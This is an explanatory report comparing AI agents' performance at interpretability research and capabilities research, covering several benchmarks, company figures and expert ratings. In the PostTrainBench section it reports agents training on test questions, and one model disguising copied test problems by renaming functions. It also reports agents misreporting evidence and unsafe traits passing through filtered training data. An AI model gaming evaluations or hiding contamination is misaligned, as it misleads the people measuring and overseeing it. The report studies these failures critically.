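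| Experiment | What people supplied | What the agent did | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A concept, a model and a dictionary of features | Wrote test texts, compared features and chose one | Three computed scores |
| Khan and colleagues | A circuit, with examples of inputs and outputs | Proposed explanations and tested them | Known role of each component |
| Wang and colleagues | A topic, criteria for success and code for 32 methods | Proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised them | A verification agent, plus human experts for 16 reproduced papers |

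### Finding one feature among 131,072

SAEScientist-Bench has 20 tasks, each of which pairs a concept with a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model. There are 17 concepts, including Portuguese, cats, tax filing and weather forecasts, and three of them appear at two layers. The agent has to pick the feature that best represents the concept from the 131,072 in that layer's dictionary. It can submit up to 64 texts at a time and find out which features are most active on them, or how active particular features are. It can't see the texts used for scoring, and it has no tool for steering the model.

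The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways. The first score compares its prominence with that of a reference feature chosen by experts:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp).

Here r_f is the average position of the agent's feature when a program sorts the whole dictionary by activity on texts that express the concept, and r_exp is the same for the reference. An equally prominent feature scores 100. The second score measures selectivity:

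Activation = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1),

where A is the chance that the feature is more active on a random text that expresses the concept than on one that doesn't. The second group includes near misses, such as English text about Portuguese. The third score measures the feature's effect on what the model writes:

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4).

GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in the model's output, from 0 to 4. T_f is the average rating after steering with the feature, T_base the rating without steering, and T_random the rating after steering in a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the average of the three.

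### A search for Portuguese

For the Portuguese task, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first listed the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. The feature it eventually chose appeared only when the agent listed the top 500. The agent then compared candidates on contrasting texts. The table shows how active three features were, including one that a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose in its own search.

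| Text | Reference feature | Luna's choice | Sol's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about Portuguese | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |

Luna's feature misses the restaurant request altogether, and the reference feature responds more strongly to English text about Portuguese than to Portuguese itself. Sol's feature responds to both Portuguese texts and to neither of the others, so it was a sensible choice. On the benchmark's own texts it separated Portuguese perfectly, and it scored 88.8 for steering, slightly above the reference feature's 85.0. But its average position in the dictionary was 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its Rank score was only

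100 × 2 × 13 / (643 + 13) ≈ 4.

Its overall score was therefore 64.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 picked the reference feature and scored 95.0, but Sol's feature may be more useful for detecting Portuguese without false alarms.

### The scores of the ten agents

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, each of which attempted every task three times. The table gives the reference and six of the agents.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
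|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agents nearly match the reference's selectivity but reach only about half its steering score. The top three differ by less than the variation between runs.

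The comparison somewhat favours the reference. The experts had used the benchmark's scoring texts to check most of their features, which helps explain why a feature that responds so strongly to Sol's English text about Portuguese still got a perfect selectivity score. The agents could only measure activity, so they had to guess which features would steer well, whereas at least one reference feature, for cats, came from a public list of features recommended for steering. Agents' features can still outscore the reference. For property listings, two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94 for steering, against 39 for the reference, although steering with them made 33% and 53% of the outputs repetitive or incoherent.

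The agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. This estimate is rough because it covers at most ten models, but it suggests that skill at this kind of interpretability work rises with general ability. Agents may therefore improve at it without specific training, though capabilities researchers will have the same improved models.

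Searching an existing dictionary is also a small part of the field. The survey by Barez and colleagues has six chapters on methods, covering extracting features, tracing circuits, decoding intermediate representations, comparing and steering models, following how mechanisms form during training, and tracing behaviour to training data. Looking up a named concept in a finished dictionary is one task within feature extraction.

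### Choosing a question

Mechanist is the only one of the three systems that has to decide what to investigate. One of its agents proposes hypotheses after searching two databases, one of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and one of 43 million papers from 26 fields. Wang and colleagues had Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist each propose ten hypotheses in four areas, using the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated Mechanist's proposals highest for novelty, impact and testability. These ratings come from one language model and cover only the proposals, so a highly rated hypothesis may still be false.

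One of Mechanist's four case studies began with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected its answers and kept only those that GPT-4o judged safe. A "student" model trained on these answers chose the unsafe option on 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. If the result holds up, screening training data for harmful content won't always catch data that makes a model unsafe.

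The finding could matter for safety, but it isn't interpretability research because it didn't require looking inside the model. It also needs independent replication. In the standard experiment, the teacher and student start from the same model, but Wang and colleagues identify the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B in their main text and as Qwen2.5-7B in an appendix.

Wang and colleagues say Mechanist can run without supervision, but they recommend that researchers set its goals and success criteria to safeguard reliability.

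### Running experiments

To test how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, Wang and colleagues gave it the central claims of 16 interpretability papers to test without the papers or their code. Three human experts scored the work. Mechanist got 87% for use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower and AI Scientist 31 to 38 points lower. On safety topics, Mechanist scored only 67% and Claude Code 48%.

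Much of the difference came from practical matters. AI Scientist used up its budget on missing software and unexpected file layouts. Claude Code handled these problems better, but in one case it replaced the steering method that the claim required with a more common one and used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. Mechanist had help from code and instructions that people had written for its 32 methods, including what to do when a method fails.

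Khan and colleagues' agent wrote more of its own code. Its attempts to run code succeeded 93% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 52% of the time with GPT-5.4. Many failures were ordinary programming errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions that were off by one because the agent had not counted the marker at the start of the text. Better tools would prevent some of these errors, and better coding models should make fewer of them.

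### Reading the results

In SAEScientist-Bench, the agents often designed good tests. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave an activation of 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. It rejected the feature after concluding that it detected the letters "cat".

On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching texts in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Its overall score was 13.9, and steering with the feature had no effect. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its feature had an activation of 70 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. In both cases, the agent ran the right test but chose a feature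 despite the test's evidence against it.

Tan and colleagues say such misreadings are frequent. More data did not reliably prevent them or lead to better choices. Luna wrote 88 texts per task on average and came last, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Claude Opus 5 tested the reference feature directly in 52 of its 60 searches, but chose a different feature in 27 of those 52. Some of the alternatives may have been as good, as Sol's was for Portuguese, so 27 out of 52 is not an error rate.

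Such mistakes are harder to make when interpreting a lower loss than when interpreting a table of activations. A rule that rejects any feature more active on the controls than on the target would have caught Claude Opus 5's mistake with Portuguese, but no such rule can determine in general which controls matter.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations in words, might help an agent read them better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that their oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods at auditing models. But the oracles gave agents no measurable help in a later experiment, which Karvonen also led (*Would this change your answer?*, August 2026).

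His team first had an agent find unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had probably caused it.

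Each experiment of this kind tests whether a particular edit to the prompt changes the behaviour, so it yields a question with a known answer. The team counted the answer as yes if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict the answer from the conversation. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, to an SAE with labelled features, or to a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation.

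Predictors did no better with any of the three tools than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools influenced the agent's predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the cause or misled the agent. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them, so the agent had to guess whether one caused the other. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

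This may also explain why oracles did better in earlier tests, which used models with planted behaviours. Such a model may represent a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an agent can find the word by looking for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already visible in the prompt. This is another reason to doubt that success on planted goals carries over to natural ones.

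Karvonen's team tested only tools that read activations. It did not allow steering or patching, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simple. The team notes in its blog post on *Would this change your answer?* that a model might represent an intent to fool a grader more clearly than it represents the cause of a coding mistake. Still, the team considers the lack of benefit in simple cases a discouraging sign for cases that are harder to check.

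Better oracles may help, but progress so far has been modest. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation.

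The agent that discovered the behaviours, by contrast, never looked inside a model. It ran 5 to 15 prompt edits per behaviour, at a total cost of about $1–2, and produced thousands of explanations. Karvonen's team expects many of these to be partly wrong, but the measured effect of each edit is reliable. Agents can therefore already do much behavioural research cheaply, which raises the standard interpretability has to beat.

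### Validating a cause

Khan and colleagues' agent works through a circuit one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a hypothesis, designs an intervention such as activation patching to test it, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times. Human raters examined this process for 17 components. With the three strongest models, nearly all the hypotheses followed from the observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. The plans for testing them scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One plan tested whether a component responded to spam words but did not test the further claim that it combined information from earlier words. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but its code failed so often that many of them produced no usable evidence.

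Testing its hypotheses raised the agent's benchmark scores only modestly. With Gemini, the agent correctly described what 83% of the circuits did, compared with 69% when Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage. With GPT-5.4, the score fell only from 63% to 60%. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did but described the components less well. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent trained on this score might learn to skip causal tests.

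The circuits in the benchmark are small, with about two components on average, so a first guess is often right. Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit of ten components that Meta's Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Some of the circuit's components look important, but disabling them has little effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight components correctly and two partly. With Gemini, which had written slightly better descriptions than Claude on the small circuits, it got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that scores on small artificial circuits are a poor predictor of how well an agent will do on a real model.

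Mechanist's work on beliefs shows how much an agent can achieve at this stage and what may still be missing. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for questions about beliefs and three that mattered for questions about facts.

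Disabling the first head reduced accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on facts at 71%. Disabling the other three reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Disabling random heads changed little. Mechanist then strengthened whichever heads suited the question, which raised accuracy more than a hint in the prompt did. The gains were smaller in larger models, falling from 15.3 percentage points in a model with 410 million parameters to 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in a model with 2.8 billion.

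The interventions are good evidence that these heads affect the answers. Wang and colleagues go further and call the result a theory of how models handle belief. But the figures would be the same if the first head just copied a place name from the prompt and the other three recalled one from training. Without the recall heads, the model would repeat "Los Angeles" whatever the question, so it would do badly on questions about facts and perfectly on questions about beliefs. A further experiment could help tell the two explanations apart by mentioning Los Angeles in the prompt without attributing a belief to anyone, then checking whether the same heads still matter.

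## How AI agents perform at capabilities research

In much of capabilities research, an agent can train the model, test it and keep whatever scores higher. That leaves less room for misreading results than in interpretability research, where an agent can run the right test and still misread the result. Researchers have measured how well agents do capabilities research on public benchmarks, and AI companies have published figures about their own work.

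### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training by themselves. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pre-trained, a benchmark to improve it on, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It can search the web but receives no training data or starter code. It must not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. Another AI agent then checks the code for cheating, and any run it flags gets the original model's score.

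The test uses four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, which cover school and competition mathematics, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), graduate-level science, medical conversations and creative writing. This makes 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and the researchers ran most of the leading agents three times on each.

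In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at writing short Python programs. Gemma initially solved none of the 20 problems the agent tested it on. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, training timed out at 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model then solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The attempt cost $4.62 for Claude and up to $30 for the GPU.

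The agent had badly misjudged how long training would take, but it could hardly overlook the mistake, and it still had time to recover.

### What the best score means

The table shows some of the scores from March 2026.

| Who trained the models | Score |
|---|---|
| The companies that released them | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Nobody, but the prompt includes worked examples | 18.1% |
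| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 7.5% |

The score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

1 / (official_i − base_i),

where official_i is the average score of the companies' own post-trained versions and base_i is that of the untrained models. With these weights, every benchmark counts equally if one measures progress as the share of the gap between those two scores that an agent closes. Claude Opus 4.6 closed on average

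(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 36%

of the gap. The performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment has the same form.

About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from two benchmarks. On function calling, it raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%, close to the official models' 85.0%. On the science questions, it raised the average from 8.5% to 25.5%, but random guessing would score 25% because the questions are multiple-choice. The untrained models had scored below chance mainly because they gave answers in the wrong format. On competition mathematics, the average rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, compared with 29.2% for the official models.

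The untrained models also do much better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, reaching 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beats that figure only because of function calling. The other six benchmarks contribute 17.5 points to its score and 18.0 points to that of the untrained models with examples. The best agent's competence in March was therefore fairly narrow, although Epoch AI, which tracks the public leaderboard, says that the average reflects broad competence at post-training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going much higher would probably require reinforcement learning, training on the output of stronger models, or new methods.

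Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for the official version. Companies use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, so these are impressive results for ten hours on one GPU. But the companies were training general assistants, whereas the agents had to improve only one score.

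The agents seldom experimented with the training method. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and worked on the data and settings. Only agents running on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit.

### The rise between model generations

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% about six months later. Part of that rise reflects the switch from Sonnet to Opus, a larger kind of model. Within each kind, scores rose by 6.5 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and by 6.1 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Those are still large gains for one generation, though Rank and colleagues ran each Sonnet model only once.

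The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The lower score is barely above that of untrained models.

Developers have since raised scores further by improving this software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems that organise the agent's search for data or separate planning, training and evaluation into explicit steps. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares several such systems with general-purpose agents running on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. One of the specialised systems, AutoTrainess, has human expertise about training built into its tools, much as Mechanist has human-written code for its interpretability methods. Higher scores for such systems are partly due to the work of the people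 who designed them.

RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks on which developers can train the agents. Such tasks already have benchmarks. Pfau and Irving want to train interpretability agents in a similar way, but they would first have to design tasks on which a better explanation reliably gets a higher score.

### Agents that trained on the test

Although all the agents showed that they knew the rules, the reviewing agent flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning training on test questions or material derived from them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied programming problems from the test and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

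Some violations look more like carelessness. The function-calling benchmark's test data is available online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it without identifying it as test data. The same agent trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on that benchmark. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so the 89% should come from a clean run if the reviewer missed nothing. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer may have missed some violations and wrongly flagged some clean runs.

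They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

Cheating is a problem in both fields, but it is often easier to establish in capabilities research, where a reviewer can search the agent's code for test questions. An interpretability agent that dismisses a high activation as negligible breaks no rule, so the reviewer has to judge whether its reading of the evidence was reasonable. Even in post-training, it can be unclear what counts as cheating. Opus 4.6 once studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but it is similar to what developers do when they work on a model's weaknesses.

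### Anthropic's training-code task

Companies can observe agents on their own research, which is more realistic than a benchmark but much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats for each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

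Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Well-optimised code could not have been made 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. It shows very rapid progress on a task with one number to improve and an automatic check, the kind of task on which the argument for early automation implies rapid progress.

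Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Even before models are ready to choose the direction themselves, they may therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes.

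The company also asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the survey contributed little, partly because of its small sample and question framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. Such an acceleration would be enough to erase a head start for interpretability.

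### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area the company measured had reached AL5.

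Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It used its own models to produce the ratings. A model might give too much credit to work by a similar model, or mistake a confident progress report for a finished task. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because the records are confidential.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the result the clearest indication so far that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances.

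The index also doesn't help compare interpretability with capabilities research. Raj and Mint both give a single share for all AI research and development. Anthropic reports safety separately only when it breaks down its computing power, and there it counts safety work as part of AI research and development, so the 26% presumably covers interpretability too. The total could be the same whether Claude leads half of the interpretability work or almost none of it.

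OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is therefore about supervised work and, like Anthropic's index, does not compare performance in interpretability and capabilities research.

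### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two NeurIPS papers, a task that required more than improving a given number. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An attempt at one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

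Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be strict judges of someone else's answer. But Wang and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in interpretability, where agents are better at running experiments than at drawing conclusions from them. Capabilities researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by working on problems with a clear score, but not when they have to decide which problems are worth scoring.

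Anthropic's own system card from September 2026, a report on a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This may seem hard to reconcile with a 52-fold speedup on the training-code task. But if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. With k = 52 and s = 0.5, the result is 1.96, slightly less than a doubling. The value of s is invented, and real research isn't a fixed sequence of steps, but the example shows how much the slow half matters. Anthropic reports one such bottleneck itself: now that Claude writes most of its code, people struggle to review it all.

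### Why the two sets of scores can't be compared

The best agent in SAEScientist-Bench reached 77% of the expert reference's score, while the best agent in PostTrainBench reached 45% of the official models' score in March. These percentages use different reference points, so the gap may not mean that agents are closer to human level in interpretability than in capabilities research.

The percentages depend heavily on the baseline. Opus 4.6 covered 36% of the distance from the untrained models to the official ones, but the same work covered only 15% when the baseline was the untrained models with worked examples in the prompt.

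The tasks are also very different. In the interpretability task, the agent picks a feature from a dictionary that someone else built, which takes little computation beyond running a model on short texts. In the post-training task, the agent has ten hours on a GPU to find data, write a training program, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. The interpretability agent is compared with experts who chose features under nearly the same scoring rules, while the post-training agent is compared with companies that had far more computing power and a broader goal. The interpretability scores also come from newer models. Some of those models, such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have now attempted post-training too. Their results could show whether the same models are good at both kinds of work, but not which kind is easier to automate.

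Comparing trends over time would avoid some of these problems. Agents have improved quickly on PostTrainBench and on Anthropic's training-code task, but interpretability has no comparable series of scores, partly because its benchmarks are so new.

### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would give the same agents projects of similar size in both fields, with the same software, computing budget and time limit. One way to match the projects is by how long a skilled researcher in each field would need to complete them. Including projects with and without a score in each field would also help separate the effect of the field from the effect of having a score.

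| Field | A program can score the result | People have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the components that carry out a rule planted in a model | Explain a behaviour that nobody has explained before |
| Capabilities | Reach a fixed loss with less computation | Propose a research direction for the next large training run |

If agents did equally well at capabilities and interpretability research when a program could score the result, and equally badly when people had to judge it, then the difference in how easily the two fields can be automated would depend on how much of each field's work a program can score. If agents did worse at interpretability in both cases, something else would be limiting them, such as a shortage of published examples to learn from.

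Researchers from each field would do some projects alone and some with agents, and the organisers would randomly choose which projects got agents. Judges would assess the results without knowing who had produced them, with two judges per result to show how often experts disagree. A later check, using more resources, would look for mistakes the judges had missed. It could involve training a larger model with a proposed recipe, or testing an explanation with new interventions on prompts that neither the agents nor the researchers had seen.

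The main measurement could be the number of hours that people spend for each result that survives these checks,

hours per sound result = hours per project / share of projects with a sound result.

Suppose that researchers working without agents need 40 hours per project in both fields and that 80% of their results are sound, so each sound result takes 50 hours. With agents, an interpretability project takes 12 hours of researchers' time, including checking, and 60% of the results are sound. A capabilities project takes 8 hours, and 80% are sound. Each sound result then takes 20 hours in interpretability and 10 in capabilities research, so agents make researchers 2.5 times as productive in interpretability and 5 times as productive in capabilities research. If 80% of the interpretability results were sound too, the gain there would be 3.3 times. These numbers are invented, but they show why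 counting only finished projects would overstate how much agents help in the field whose mistakes are harder to find.

The organisers would also have to record waiting time and computation, because saving labour doesn't speed up a field limited by a shortage of chips. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the difference between the fields was growing.

Such an experiment would be expensive. The organisers would need about 80 agent-assisted projects in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if 60% of projects produced sound results in one field and 80% in the other. If people also did 80 projects in each field without agents, at 40 hours each, those projects would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. A smaller trial could detect a very large difference.

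The choice of projects could decide the result of a matched experiment. Choosing speedruns would make capabilities research look easy to automate, and choosing feature searches would do the same for interpretability. The organisers could reduce this bias by drawing projects at random from work that researchers in each field had done over the past year. For capabilities research, most records of that work are inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that the companies choose to release. The experiment would therefore probably need the companies' cooperation.

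## A numerical comparison of research areas

Until someone runs such an experiment, informed judgement is the closest substitute. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff* (January 2026), Jan Wehner rated ten areas of AI research by how much automation is likely to speed them up. Wehner, a technical governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had previously worked on interpretability.

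Wehner wanted to predict the order in which these areas will reach a tenfold speedup, which doesn't require full automation. He gave no dates, and he thinks his conclusions would be about the same for any speedup between 2 and 30 times. The earlier forecasts he mentions treat AI research as a single field. In one of them, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be three times faster by 2029.

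### How Wehner made the ratings

Wehner chose five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research, including interpretability. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and weighted the factors by how important he thought they were.

| Factor | Weight | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | The work divides into short tasks |
| Insight or engineering | 1.5 | The work is mostly engineering and routine |
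| Data availability | 0.2 | There are many papers and open codebases to train on |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | Success and failure are easy to recognise |
| Compute or labour | 2.5 | Compute is not the main bottleneck |
| Scheming risk | 0.4 | A misaligned AI system is unlikely to sabotage the work |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | AI companies have strong reasons to automate the work |

The feedback factor draws on Carlsmith's three classes of research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. For his own ratings, Wehner skimmed papers from each area and read AI-written reports on researchers' daily work. He counted papers on Google Scholar to judge how much data was available, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate ten papers from each area for how much insight they required.

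He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate every area on every factor, and gave his own judgement 5/3 of the weight of the three models together. If the models count equally, each rating is

r = (5w + a₁ + a₂ + a₃) / 8,

where w is Wehner's rating and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the models' ratings. The models therefore supply three eighths of each number directly, and they also influenced Wehner's share through the reports and Haiku's ratings. They are not very independent judges, since they probably learned about these fields from much the same public writing that he read.

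### Interpretability comes fifth of six

The table gives the ratings for interpretability and the five capabilities areas. "Efficiency" means making training and use of a model cheaper.

| Factor | Interpretability | Pre-training | Post-training | Data | Agent software | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 7.62 | 3.12 | 5.00 | 6.12 | 7.50 | 6.12 |
| Insight or engineering | 4.56 | 6.12 | 6.75 | 8.86 | 7.50 | 6.23 |
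| Data availability | 4.88 | 7.75 | 7.00 | 6.38 | 5.88 | 7.00 |
| Feedback quality | 3.88 | 7.50 | 7.38 | 6.00 | 7.50 | 9.12 |
| Compute or labour | 7.88 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 6.62 | 5.25 |
| Scheming risk | 2.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Economic incentive | 3.88 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.00 | 8.75 | 9.12 |
| **Weighted average** | **5.53** | **5.37** | **6.21** | **6.22** | **7.35** | **7.09** |

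Each result is the sum of the ratings multiplied by their weights, divided by the sum of the weights, which is 8.6. For interpretability this gives

(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 = 47.58 / 8.6 ≈ 5.53.

Interpretability scores higher than only pre-training, and the margin is so small that lowering interpretability's feedback rating by 0.6 would reverse the order. The five capabilities areas average 6.45 and the five safety areas average 5.21. Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. He makes an exception for pre-training because it depends so heavily on compute.

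Within safety research, interpretability ranks third, behind the evaluation of dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

### Recalculating the results without some of the factors

Interpretability scores 0.92 points lower than the capabilities average. It loses 1.05 points for poorer feedback but gains 1.00 for needing less compute, so the two heaviest factors almost cancel out. Most of the remaining gap comes from its greater need for insight (0.44 points), higher risk of sabotage (0.31) and weaker economic incentive (0.31).

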